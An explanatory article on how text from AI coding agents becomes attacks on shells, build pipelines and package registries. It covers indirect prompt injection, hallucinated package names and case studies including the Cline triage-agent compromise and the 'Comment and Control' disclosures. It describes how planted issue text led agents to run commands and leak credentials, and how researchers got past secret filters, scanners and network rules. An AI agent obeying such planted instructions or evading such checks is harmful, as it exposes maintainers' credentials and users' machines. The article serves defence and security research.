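# How the output of AI coding tools becomes an attack on shells, build pipelines and repositories

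## How text written by a model comes to be run as a command

AI coding tools write and change software using a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Early tools suggested a few lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. The makers of a coding agent connect the model to tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code, often without a person approving each step. The model still produces only text, but that text becomes an attack when an outsider has influenced it and another program acts on it, either on a developer's computer or on the servers that test and publish software. Security researchers demonstrated the flaw in a small maths plug-in in 2023, and incidents in widely used software followed in 2025 and 2026.

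An interpreter is a program that treats text as instructions and carries them out. A shell runs the commands a programmer types, and a workflow engine runs the jobs listed in a file. A package installer takes the name of a package, which is a bundle of ready-made code, then downloads it and may run its setup scripts. An instruction to delete a folder is harmless in an email or a chat window, but the same text entered in a shell deletes the folder. The danger of model output therefore depends largely on where it goes next. A mistake in a command can take effect before anyone has looked at it, unlike the same mistake in a comment.

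### One issue, followed through a workflow

Many of the cases involve GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories and where anyone with an account can usually report a problem by opening an "issue". GitHub also offers a build pipeline (programmers say CI/CD), which tests, builds and publishes software when something happens in a repository. A file called a workflow specifies what to run and on which event, and a machine called a runner carries it out. According to a 2026 security article by Microsoft, which owns GitHub, a runner may receive the repository's contents, the text of issues, an access token for GitHub, and keys for cloud accounts, outside services and publishing packages. Programmers call such tokens, keys and passwords secrets.

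In a routine case, a user opens an issue to report that an app crashes on its settings page. The project has a triage agent, a coding agent that automatically reads new issues to label, answer or route them. Opening the issue is an event, so GitHub starts a runner to execute the workflow. The runner hosts the harness, the ordinary software between the model and the machine. The harness fetches the issue's title and body and forms the prompt by joining them to the maintainers' instructions, which are to find the relevant code and choose a label. The model returns text that the harness can parse as a request to search the repository for the settings page. The harness checks that the workflow permits this tool, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to apply the label "bug", and the harness applies it with the GitHub token.

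Nothing has gone wrong here, and the harness, not the model, performed every action. But a stranger wrote part of the prompt, and the runner held credentials throughout. Microsoft found the same arrangement in different vendors' products, where outside content goes into a prompt and software acts on the answer. Most of these products have filters and standing instructions meant to keep a user's text separate from the maintainers' orders, and problems start when those safeguards fail.

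### Script injection, prompt injection and improper output handling

Build pipelines were vulnerable to script injection before they used models. In script injection, a workflow pastes outside text, such as the title of an issue, directly into a command. The shell receives a single string, and nothing in that string marks which part the maintainer wrote, so any shell syntax in the title becomes part of the program. The long-established fix is to pass the title separately, as a value that the shell never parses as code. SQL injection is a similar flaw in database queries and has a similar fix.

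In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads as data, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

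OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, lists "improper output handling" among the ten main risks in software built on language models. Its entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers programs that pass a model's output to other components without enough checking. The first example is output that goes directly into a shell or a function that executes code. Because whoever writes the prompt can steer the output, OWASP compares passing it on unchecked to giving users indirect access to extra functions. It advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user and check what it produces before running it.

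The distinction matters for repairs. In the triage example, prompt injection would explain why the model produced a command the maintainers never wanted, and improper output handling would explain why the machine ran it. If the harness has an allowlist, a list of the only commands or tools an agent may use, and it lets the model do nothing but apply one of six labels, a successful injection can do little more than mislabel an issue. If the harness accepts any shell command, the maintainers are relying on the model never to produce a harmful one, whatever text it reads.

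The category fell from fifth place to tenth in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, even though its scope grew. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the entry now includes terminals and code editors that act on control characters in a model's output. The fall is only weak evidence that the problem has become less common, because a community vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents make up a quarter.

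### The LangChain calculator

An early example is a plug-in for LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to other software. The plug-in answered maths questions written in plain English by having the model turn each question into Python code, which an evaluator then ran to get the result. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) explains that the design relied on the prompt to restrict the model to code about maths. But a user could enter an instruction instead of a question and get the model to output code of the user's choosing, and the evaluator could run any Python code. Anyone with access to the plug-in could therefore run programs on the machine that hosted it.

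A third party reported the flaw publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain did not fix it quickly, so at the end of March NVIDIA requested an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on 5 April and lists versions through 0.0.131 as vulnerable; NVIDIA says version 0.0.141 fixed the flaw. LangChain later removed the plug-in from its core library, along with two others in which injected text could redirect a web request or alter a database query. The flaw's severity score, which measures what the flaw permits, is 9.8 out of 10, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation when it assessed the record in February 2025.

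The record lists the flaw under the general class for injection, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component", which also covers script injection. MITRE now has a separate entry, CWE-1426, for model output that a program fails to validate. The older class fits the way the program handled the model's output, since an evaluator limited to numbers and arithmetic would have prevented the flaw whatever the model wrote. It fits the model's input less well, because a programmer has to know which elements are special to neutralize them, and any ordinary sentence in a prompt might be special.

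### Why a model does not keep instructions apart from data

A model receives the maintainers' instructions, the stranger's issue and the results of earlier searches as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and predicts the next token. A database that receives a parameterised query, by contrast, gets the command separately from the values and does not run anything the values contain. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely remedied the way SQL injection was. NVIDIA had already attributed the problem in 2023 to a single prompt containing both control and data.

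Developers try to separate instructions from data. A harness can put markers around the issue text, and a separate filter can search for injections. A model's makers can also train it to rank its operator's instructions above anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. The markers are themselves tokens, and training only makes some continuations less likely. Even a well-trained model that ignores planted text nearly every time might still follow a new wording.

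His alternative is to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program. On this view, a language model stays confusable, so designers should plan for the case where an attacker can use every tool the model can call. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, similarly wants security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can reach (OWASP, 2026). This seems the right assumption for design, but only experiments can show how often models actually follow planted text.

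### How hostile text gets into the output

An attacker can exploit an agent like the one in the triage example by planting malicious text in an issue, a comment, a web page or a source file and waiting for the agent to read it. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine, because the agent already has it.

Hostile instructions can also come from add-ons that users install in a coding agent. The agent loads prompts from these add-ons, and the harness presents them to the model as legitimate guidance. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies one version of this attack, which it calls "dependency steering". A malicious "skill", a set of instructions that a user adds to an agent for some kind of task, leads the model to recommend a package of the attacker's choice. The recommendation looks ordinary to the person who asked for code. A filter that inspects issues and web pages would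 miss the instructions because they were installed with the skill.

Some of a model's mistakes recur, so an attacker who knows which ones can also prepare for them without tampering with the model's input. Researchers have measured these recurring mistakes most closely in the names of software packages.

### Package names that do not exist

Python programmers mostly install packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers mostly use one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either. When a model writes code, it often names packages to install, and some of them don't exist. Trying to install one of these normally produces an error. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installer downloads the attacker's package, and installation alone can run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the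 older practice of registering misspellings of popular package names.

The main early study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), gave 16 models coding tasks that were either based on popular Stack Overflow questions or written by another model from descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python. Each model produced 19,200 samples per language, for a total of 576,000. To learn which packages a sample needed, the researchers collected any install commands in it and asked the model to name the packages, once from the finished code and once from the original task. They then checked each name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

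The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest, at 3.59%. An attacker has little use for an error that occurs only once, so the test of whether names recur is probably more important than these counts. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. Restricting the models to their more probable words didn't help, which suggests that the invented name is often a probable one.

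In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. According to Churilov's revised figures from November 2026, which replace the paper's higher original ones, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions named a package that did not exist at the time. DeepSeek, the only one of the five whose weights anyone can download, was at 4.8%, so the wide gap between open and commercial models had closed at this level. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could catch users of several companies' products.

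The match with the best results of 2024 needs some caution. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen's team asked the models to list the packages they needed. The prompts had also been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, which would lower the rates. The test did not cover agents that look up a package before naming it, and such agents might avoid many of these errors.

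Small models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages, and a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named. But large models also fail when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with a nonexistent package misled 16 of 17 models. The largest of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. In a second case, the model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed a fictitious package to Microsoft, which gives a reader who believes it less reason to check.

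Attackers have so far made little visible use of invented package names. Of 2,282 such names in Churilov's data, 25 (roughly 1%) appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. Registry records alone don't show whether the others belong to attackers, researchers or defenders reserving a name to keep it safe. Churilov also accidentally exposed the list of shared names at the end of April. People registered those names no more often than the rest, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, though this doesn't establish that the people behind the malware chose the names because of model errors.

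Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists before installing it doesn't protect against an attacker who has already published one under that name, because the check will find the attacker's package.

### Why a build pipeline raises the stakes

A developer working at a desk has at least a chance to notice a bad suggestion. In a pipeline, an event starts the run, so a stranger can trigger a triage agent at any hour by opening an issue. The model may process that issue before any maintainer has read it. Microsoft notes that on a public repository the stranger can also read the workflow file in advance and see which tools the agent has, because the file is stored in the repository.

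David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. On a runner, those tools may reach the workflow's secrets, including its credentials. A sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, may block access to some of them. The damage is limited to labels if the token can only label issues, but a token that can publish packages exposes everyone who installs the project's next release. Attacking users through software they already trust and install is called a supply chain attack. In the case of the coding agent Cline, the attack began with an issue title and led to an altered package.

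## Cline, 2025 to 2026: from an issue title to an altered package

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs inside code editors such as VS Code. The company, also called Cline, reports 5 million installs and publishes a command-line version on npm. On 17 February 2026 an outsider published a new release of the command-line version, and for about eight hours anyone who installed it also got a second program they had not asked for. The intruder used a publishing token that had probably leaked through the triage agent on Cline's repository. Security researcher Adnan Khan, who had reported the weakness to Cline seven weeks earlier, called it "Clinejection".

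### A triage agent with a shell

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to respond first to new issues. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a component that the company supplies for GitHub workflows. According to Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), one setting let anyone with a GitHub account start the workflow by opening an issue. Another gave the model a shell and tools to read, write and search files and to fetch web pages. The workflow also pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt, so a stranger could write part of the prompt for a model that could run any command on the runner.

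The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only secret the job could access directly was the model's API key. Someone reviewing the triage workflow by itself might have concluded that, at worst, an attacker could steal the key and run up a large bill.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository that he controlled, using his own model key and changing only a logging option. He used an issue title to instruct the model to install a package, and the model complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The attacker's code would run during the installation, before the model could inspect it, and the install command itself looked like routine maintenance.

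### The shared cache as a bridge

A build job usually needs hundreds of packages that other people wrote, and downloading them every time is slow. GitHub therefore offers a cache, where one job can save a folder under a label and a later job can use that label to retrieve it. Jobs that run on a repository's main branch share one cache. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that this includes jobs whose workflows don't set up caching. The triage job could therefore write to the cache even though it didn't need it.

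Cline's nightly release job restored its packages from the same cache as the triage job. The label on a saved package folder identified the list of packages it was supposed to match, but not who had saved it. An attacker who controlled the triage job could therefore save altered files under the right label, and the release job would restore them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. This attack, called cache poisoning, required no permission to edit the release job, or to start it, since it ran on a schedule every night.

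GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and Cline's triage job lacked permission to delete one. Khan argues that GitHub weakened this protection in November 2025, when it began clearing old entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded its size limit instead of once a day.

GitHub has since restricted access to the cache. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), every job used to get a token that could read and write the cache. Since June 2026, jobs started by events that outsiders can trigger can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. GitHub's examples of such events include a comment on an issue. Opening an issue needs no special permission either, so the rule as worded should cover a workflow like Cline's. Maintainers can now also limit cache access for a single workflow or job.

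### Nightly tokens that could publish any release

Cline published stable releases and nightly experimental builds. Unlike the stable release job, the nightly jobs used the cache. They also held three publishing tokens, one each for the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX (another site for editor extensions) and npm.

Anyone who stole the nightly tokens could also publish stable releases on all three sites. The two extension sites tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its stable and nightly extensions under the same identity. npm can tie a token to a single package, but this wouldn't have helped because Cline's nightly and stable command-line tools were versions of the same package.

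Cline later told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, and that this had "helped reduce exposure". But the approval was a step in Cline's own release process, which a thief with the token can skip by publishing straight to the registry, as happened with the February release.

### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan found the weakness in late December. On 1 January 2026 he sent a private report through GitHub and emailed the security address that Cline advertised. Another researcher tried to help by asking Cline's team on the chat service Discord. Khan wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January and to the chief executive on X on 18 January. None of them replied. He sent a last email on 7 February, received a ticket number, and published his findings on 9 February.

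Cline fixed the workflow within about thirty minutes of publication, according to Snyk. By then, Khan's report had gone unaddressed for 39 days. The security company Aikido had also warned publicly about the same kind of misconfiguration.

On 10 February Cline confirmed the problem and told Khan it had replaced the relevant credentials. The same day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed the information on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all three publishing tokens and audited every release since 21 December. Each extension release matched a tagged version in the repository, and all 41 npm versions matched the source code. Cline concluded that its users didn't need to do anything, and called its response time to the January report "unacceptable".

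The assurance about the tokens was wrong. On 9 February Cline had deleted a different npm token, and the exposed one still worked. The audit could not have caught this, because it checked for releases by an attacker, who had not made one yet. Cline needed to check which tokens npm would still accept, and it had a specific reason to, since a stranger had just claimed that the old ones were valid. Cline admitted the mistake to Khan on 17 February, after someone had used the token.

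### What the altered package did

An unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory in a public database of software flaws. The only change from the legitimate version 2.2.3 was a script that npm runs automatically after installation. The script installed a program called OpenClaw.

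OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer, where it can execute commands and read files. It is not malware, but the people who installed Cline that morning had not chosen to install OpenClaw.

Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns people against installing it, and revoked the correct token. The attack did not affect Cline's VS Code extension or JetBrains plug-in.

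The security company StepSecurity had flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that a user account had published it, whereas earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline. The release also lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that connects a package to the repository and build that produced it. These warning signs were public almost from the start, but they did not stop a normal installation.

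StepSecurity is also the source of the usual estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The estimate is plausible, because *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the thirty days up to the attack, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. Not every download represents a victim, since one machine can download a package repeatedly and security scanners download packages too. Some installations did go through, because Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

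### How the intruder got the token

Khan showed that the injection worked on a copy of the repository, and Cline confirmed that someone used an exposed npm token. The evidence connecting these two facts comes from traces the intruder left behind.

Khan found the first traces in Cline's nightly release jobs, several of which failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step that almost never fails had stopped without producing any output. Khan recognised the symptom because a proof-of-concept cache-poisoning tool he had released earlier causes it when something goes wrong. The restored cache also seemed to be missing the packages it should have contained. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned the cache, perhaps with his tool. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but wrote that the original entry point was unclear.

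The security researcher Michael Bargury found more evidence, a deleted issue from 28 January, in a public archive of GitHub activity. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) describes how the issue's title contained planted instructions that closely followed Khan's tests. The account that opened the issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's own automation. It closed the issue about five minutes later, changed the title to "user error", and opened and closed more test issues over the next three days. The nightly failures began just as this testing ended.

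The issue appeared twelve days before Khan's article, so the attacker did not get the method from the article. Bargury thinks the attacker had been watching Khan's activity on GitHub, and Khan confirmed to him that the test copy had been publicly visible. If Bargury is right, the attacker could have learned the method from Khan's experiments even though his report was private. Snyk's summary, in which an unknown actor exploits the flaw eight days after disclosure, gets the order of events wrong, because by then Cline had removed the workflow and the intruder needed only the token.

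Bargury's first note on the case, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the confirmed point of entry, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. The archive shows that someone tried the injection on the real repository, and Khan's tests make it likely that the attempt worked. But neither researcher cites a log of Cline's agent carrying out the instruction, and Bargury could not recover the script the instruction led to. His report also dates the credential theft to the minute the issue appeared, although by his own description of the attack, the thief had to wait for a nightly job to run.

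The publisher of the altered package is harder to identify. Bargury attributes it to the account that opened the issue and thinks the owner was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. He points to the harmless payload and to the same account's attempt, a day earlier, on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. This is a reasonable guess about motive, but the release came nearly three weeks after the issue, and someone else could have obtained the token in that time. The anonymous email of 10 February suggests that someone had the credentials by then, but it does not show who. The Hacker News reported that the attacker's identity and aims were unknown.

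Cline's advisory attributes the release to a compromised token but doesn't explain how the token leaked. The opening lines of Cline's post-mortem, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, also start with the compromised token. Neither contradicts Khan or Bargury, and Cline's letter to Khan calls the token "the exposed one". *Incident 1680* itself is cautious and says that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the triage workflow and the cache.

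### The disagreement about severity

Cline's advisory carries the lowest severity rating, "LOW". Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, agrees and compares the attack to a prank. He notes that the altered package did not install or start OpenClaw's gateway, the background service that keeps the agent running. He thinks affected users did not need to replace their passwords and keys.

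Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous payload because its gateway survives a restart, can execute commands, and can access any key the user can. That is fair once somebody has set OpenClaw up, but Plate points out that the altered package did not do so. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script requested the latest version, so machines that ran it in mid-February should have received one without the flaw. Snyk nonetheless advises affected users to replace any credentials on the machine. That seems sensible where it is easy to do, even though Cline found no evidence of exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database.

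Bargury rejects the low rating: "This is as high as it gets". He also considers Cline's term "unauthorized publication" too mild for a breach of the company's release credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) classifies the package more harshly than Cline did, listing it as malicious code based on reports from Amazon and Google. GitHub's malware feed, which uses the same advisory number as the "LOW" entry, followed in September 2026.

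Much of this dispute is about what the rating should measure. "Low" is defensible as a measure of the effect on people who installed version 2.3.0, but badly misleading as a measure of how exposed Cline was. The payload was mild because the intruder chose it, not because Cline's defences limited it. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole keys from every machine it reached.

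The extension would have been a much larger target, because many users let it update automatically and it runs with their full permissions. Snyk, which discloses a security partnership with Cline, describes a backdoored extension as the main risk. It isn't known whether the intruder ever had a working VS Code Marketplace token. The anonymous email mentioned only npm and OpenVSX.

### One new failure among several old ones

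Khan and Snyk both write that each technique in the chain was already known. Snyk compares the case with a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of AI software, in which attackers used a badly configured GitHub workflow to get their code into the build and publish malicious packages on PyPI. That attack did not require prompt injection, but the two cases look much alike once the attacker controls a job in the pipeline.

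The method of entry was new. To run code in a project's pipeline, an outsider used to need a contribution that the pipeline would build, a maintainer's stolen account, or a script injection flaw. Cline's workflow would run code for anyone who could describe the task persuasively in an issue title.

A triage agent has to read the issue, so the same words would still have reached the model if the developers had followed Snyk's advice never to insert titles or comments directly into a prompt. Khan instead recommended limiting what the model's output could do, by removing the shell and the tools for writing and editing files. The model could still have read files and made the few GitHub requests that triage needs.

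The other failures were familiar build-pipeline problems. A job that strangers could trigger shared a cache with a job that held publishing tokens, and tokens for experimental builds could also publish stable builds. Nobody acted on a security report. After the disclosure, Cline deleted the wrong token and did not check the result.

These ordinary failures affected the outcome more than the model did. If Cline had acted on the report in the first week of January, the repository would have had no triage agent when the issue arrived on 28 January. Even after the theft, revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the npm release. A better-trained model might have refused the instruction in the title, but Cline's other arrangements would have remained just as vulnerable to an attacker who found another way in.

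### What Cline changed

Cline removed the triage agent and a similar bot that reviewed proposed code changes. It told Khan that it was working on a safer design for any future version, with stricter limits on privileges and access to secrets. It also stopped using the cache in the jobs that handle publishing credentials, so an attacker who controls another job can no longer use the cache to reach those credentials.

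In its advisory, Cline announces a move to what npm calls trusted publishing. The pipeline proves its identity to npm each time it publishes and gets a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal. How much of this was new is unclear. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, but Cline wrote in its letter of 11 February that "authorized Cline org accounts" had published them. The likely explanation, based on Plate's reading of the package records, is that Cline had turned on trusted publishing without turning off the older tokens.

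If so, the system was in place on 17 February and the intruder bypassed it. npm's documentation recommends restricting the older tokens once trusted publishing works. Cline's advisory says the company revoked the compromised token, but it doesn't mention blocking token-based publishing in general.

Khan had also recommended publishing nightly builds under a separate package name, with credentials that work only for that name. Cline's letters to him do not mention this, and a nightly build from 17 February that Plate examined still used the stable package's name. Cline promised to deal promptly with security reports sent through GitHub or to its security inbox.

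## Agents in GitHub workflows that exposed their own credentials

The intruder at Cline needed a shared cache to reach the publishing tokens, because the triage job held little worth stealing. In other GitHub workflows, the agent could access valuable credentials and write to a public page, so a planted instruction could make it post a token there. Three disclosures, the first in December 2025, showed this with products from Google, Anthropic and GitHub. It is harder to say who was responsible, because the companies had documented some of the risks and left many of the settings to maintainers.

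### PromptPwnd

Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* (December 2025) described a pattern that the security company Aikido had found in workflows on GitHub and on GitLab, a similar site. The workflow puts a stranger's text into a prompt and gives the model tools that can run commands or edit issues, in a job that also holds secrets. Either the model uses the tools itself or a later step puts its answer into a command. Daelman names four products that maintainers had set up this way: Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Workflows usually call them through ready-made components called actions.

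His example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, which used Google's action to triage issues. The workflow passed each issue's title and body as separate values, which prevented script injection, but the model still read them. Google had also set an allowlist of four commands, which let the model print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. The job held a GitHub token, a Gemini API key and a Google Cloud token, so the model could write a token into an issue by editing it, though none of the four commands looks dangerous alone.

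Daelman tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The model followed instructions planted in an issue and put the credentials in the issue's text. Whether anything on an allowlist accepts free text therefore matters more than the list's length. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report.

Aikido has published little evidence for its most quoted claim, that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman doesn't name the five, and he says that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths and that some required a collaborator's permissions. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido was withholding evidence while it worked with companies on fixes. That is a normal reason, but without the evidence readers can't tell whether an outsider could have stolen anything from the five.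 Aikido also sells a scanner for this kind of flaw, although it released its detection rules for anyone to use.

In May 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence that the pattern was common. The team built a program that traces outside text through workflow files and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and the team confirmed 496 as exploitable. They counted a flaw as exploitable if a stranger's text could reach an agent, or a sensitive command that uses a model's answer, without an effective check on who had sent it, whether or not the model would obey the text. The team reported 187 of the 343 previously unknown flaws, and 24 of the 26 maintainers who replied accepted or fixed the problem.

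### Settings that let strangers start the agent

By default, the GitHub actions for Claude Code and Codex run only for users with write access, the permission to change a repository's code. One setting in Claude Code's action lets anyone trigger it. Daelman calls this setting "extremely dangerous", because in Aikido's tests an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This was true even when the workflow did not include the issue's text in the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.

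Codex has a similar setting, and its action also gives up administrator rights on the runner by default. According to Daelman, a maintainer would have to weaken both protections to make the workflow vulnerable. GitHub's AI Inference mostly sends a prompt and returns an answer. It becomes risky when a maintainer turns on an option that connects the model to GitHub's own tools, because an injected instruction can then make the model use the workflow's token.

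Most actions leave this check to the maintainer. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions listed or described as AI-related, though nearly a third did not use a language model. Only 21 of the 1,033 had a setting for who may start them. Among the ten most widely used, only Claude Code's and Codex's main actions had one. Maintainers who used Google's Gemini action or GitHub's AI Inference had to write a check into the workflow themselves.

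### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three more agents, two of which he had tested with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. He named the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked machines. The attacker doesn't need such a server, because both the instructions and the stolen data travel through GitHub. A firewall can't simply block GitHub, since the agent needs it to work.

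The table is based on ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The last column comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository's code.

| Agent | Text the agent read | Public way out | Vendor's response | Bounty | Public advisory |
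|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Review comment on the pull request, or the workflow's log | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and added security notes to the documentation | $100 | None |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title, body and comments of an issue | Comment on the issue | Accepted the report and added protective instructions to the prompt | $1,337 | None |
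| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Body of an issue, including text invisible on the normal page | File in a pull request that the agent opens | Closed the report, reopened it, then called the flaw a known limitation | $500 | None |

Anthropic's tool had the fewest defences. It pasted the pull request's title directly into the prompt and started Claude without restricting its tools. Every command Claude ran inherited the job's credentials. In Guan's test, the credentials appeared in a review comment, presented as a security finding.

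Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and by default GitHub doesn't give secrets to workflows started by pull requests from forks. A repository that kept this default would have had no API key to leak to a stranger in this way. Guan says that some repositories override the default, but it is easy to miss that the attack depends on this when accounts describe it as needing no action from the victim.

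Anthropic responded by blocking the command that Guan had used to find the credentials. Guan objected that other ordinary commands can reach the same data and that a security reviewer should have only the tools it needs. He told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with different text, but that he had not tried a full bypass of the fix.

Guan says that Google also added "guardrail prompts" but left the Gemini agent with the same tools. Wang and colleagues did not count such prompts as a defence when deciding whether a workflow was exploitable. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a longer study by Guan and the Johns Hopkins group, describes a successful attack on a workflow built on Google's action, even though the workflow already labelled the user's text as untrusted and allowed only certain commands.

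Copilot Agent was the best defended of the three. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned the agent's changes for credentials before they left the runner, and restricted its network connections. Guan bypassed all three measures. The filter covered only the shell's own environment, so the shell could still find the credentials in other programs on the runner. The scanner looked for credentials in their usual form, so it missed them in a different form. The network rules had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so the agent sent the credentials there in an ordinary-looking file.

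This attack required someone at the project to assign the issue to Copilot. That person would have seen only a harmless request, because Guan had put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but described the exposure as "a previously identified architectural limitation".

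The bounties are a poor guide to severity. Anthropic scored Guan's finding 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It scored a set of flaws in its main Claude Code action lower, at 7.8, but paid another researcher, RyotaK, $4,800 for them. Anthropic probably paid less for Guan's finding because it did not regard the review tool as offering resistance to prompt injection, since it told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

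Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents. Daelman had already described the pattern in four products but published a full demonstration only for Gemini CLI, so Guan's claim is fair if read narrowly. Fendley and colleagues then extended the work with a program that writes an attack for a particular workflow and revises it until it succeeds. They report that an attacker could hijack 4,174 GitHub workflows across 15 widely used actions.

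That is more than eight times the number Wang and colleagues confirmed. The two teams used different samples and definitions. Fendley and colleagues also consider attacks in which a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text, as with Copilot, whereas Wang and colleagues treat a workflow as protected if it effectively limits who can start the agent. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

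An agent that can leak a credential won't necessarily do so when asked. *GitInject* (2026), a set of tests on similar workflows, planted direct requests for the GitHub token in issues, but these failed against both a Claude and a Gemini set-up. In the same tests, a Codex workflow leaked a live token after the agent read instructions in a pull request. An earlier step had saved the token in a file on the runner, and Codex's sandbox allowed the agent to read it. A flaw in how Claude Code's action handled files led to Microsoft's disclosure.

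### An isolated shell beside an unprotected file reader

Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts on public repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) later counted 47 such attempts on GitHub, most often aimed at credentials. Microsoft examined the main Claude Code action, a different product from the review tool that Guan tested. Wang and colleagues found the Claude Code action in 5,212 workflows, far more than any other action in their study.

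Anthropic had already protected the tool that runs shell commands, but the tool that reads files had no such protection. When a maintainer opened a workflow to users without write access, the action automatically removed secrets from the shell's environment and ran the shell in a sandbox. RyotaK writes in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that Anthropic decided to remove the secrets after he reported ways to extract them.

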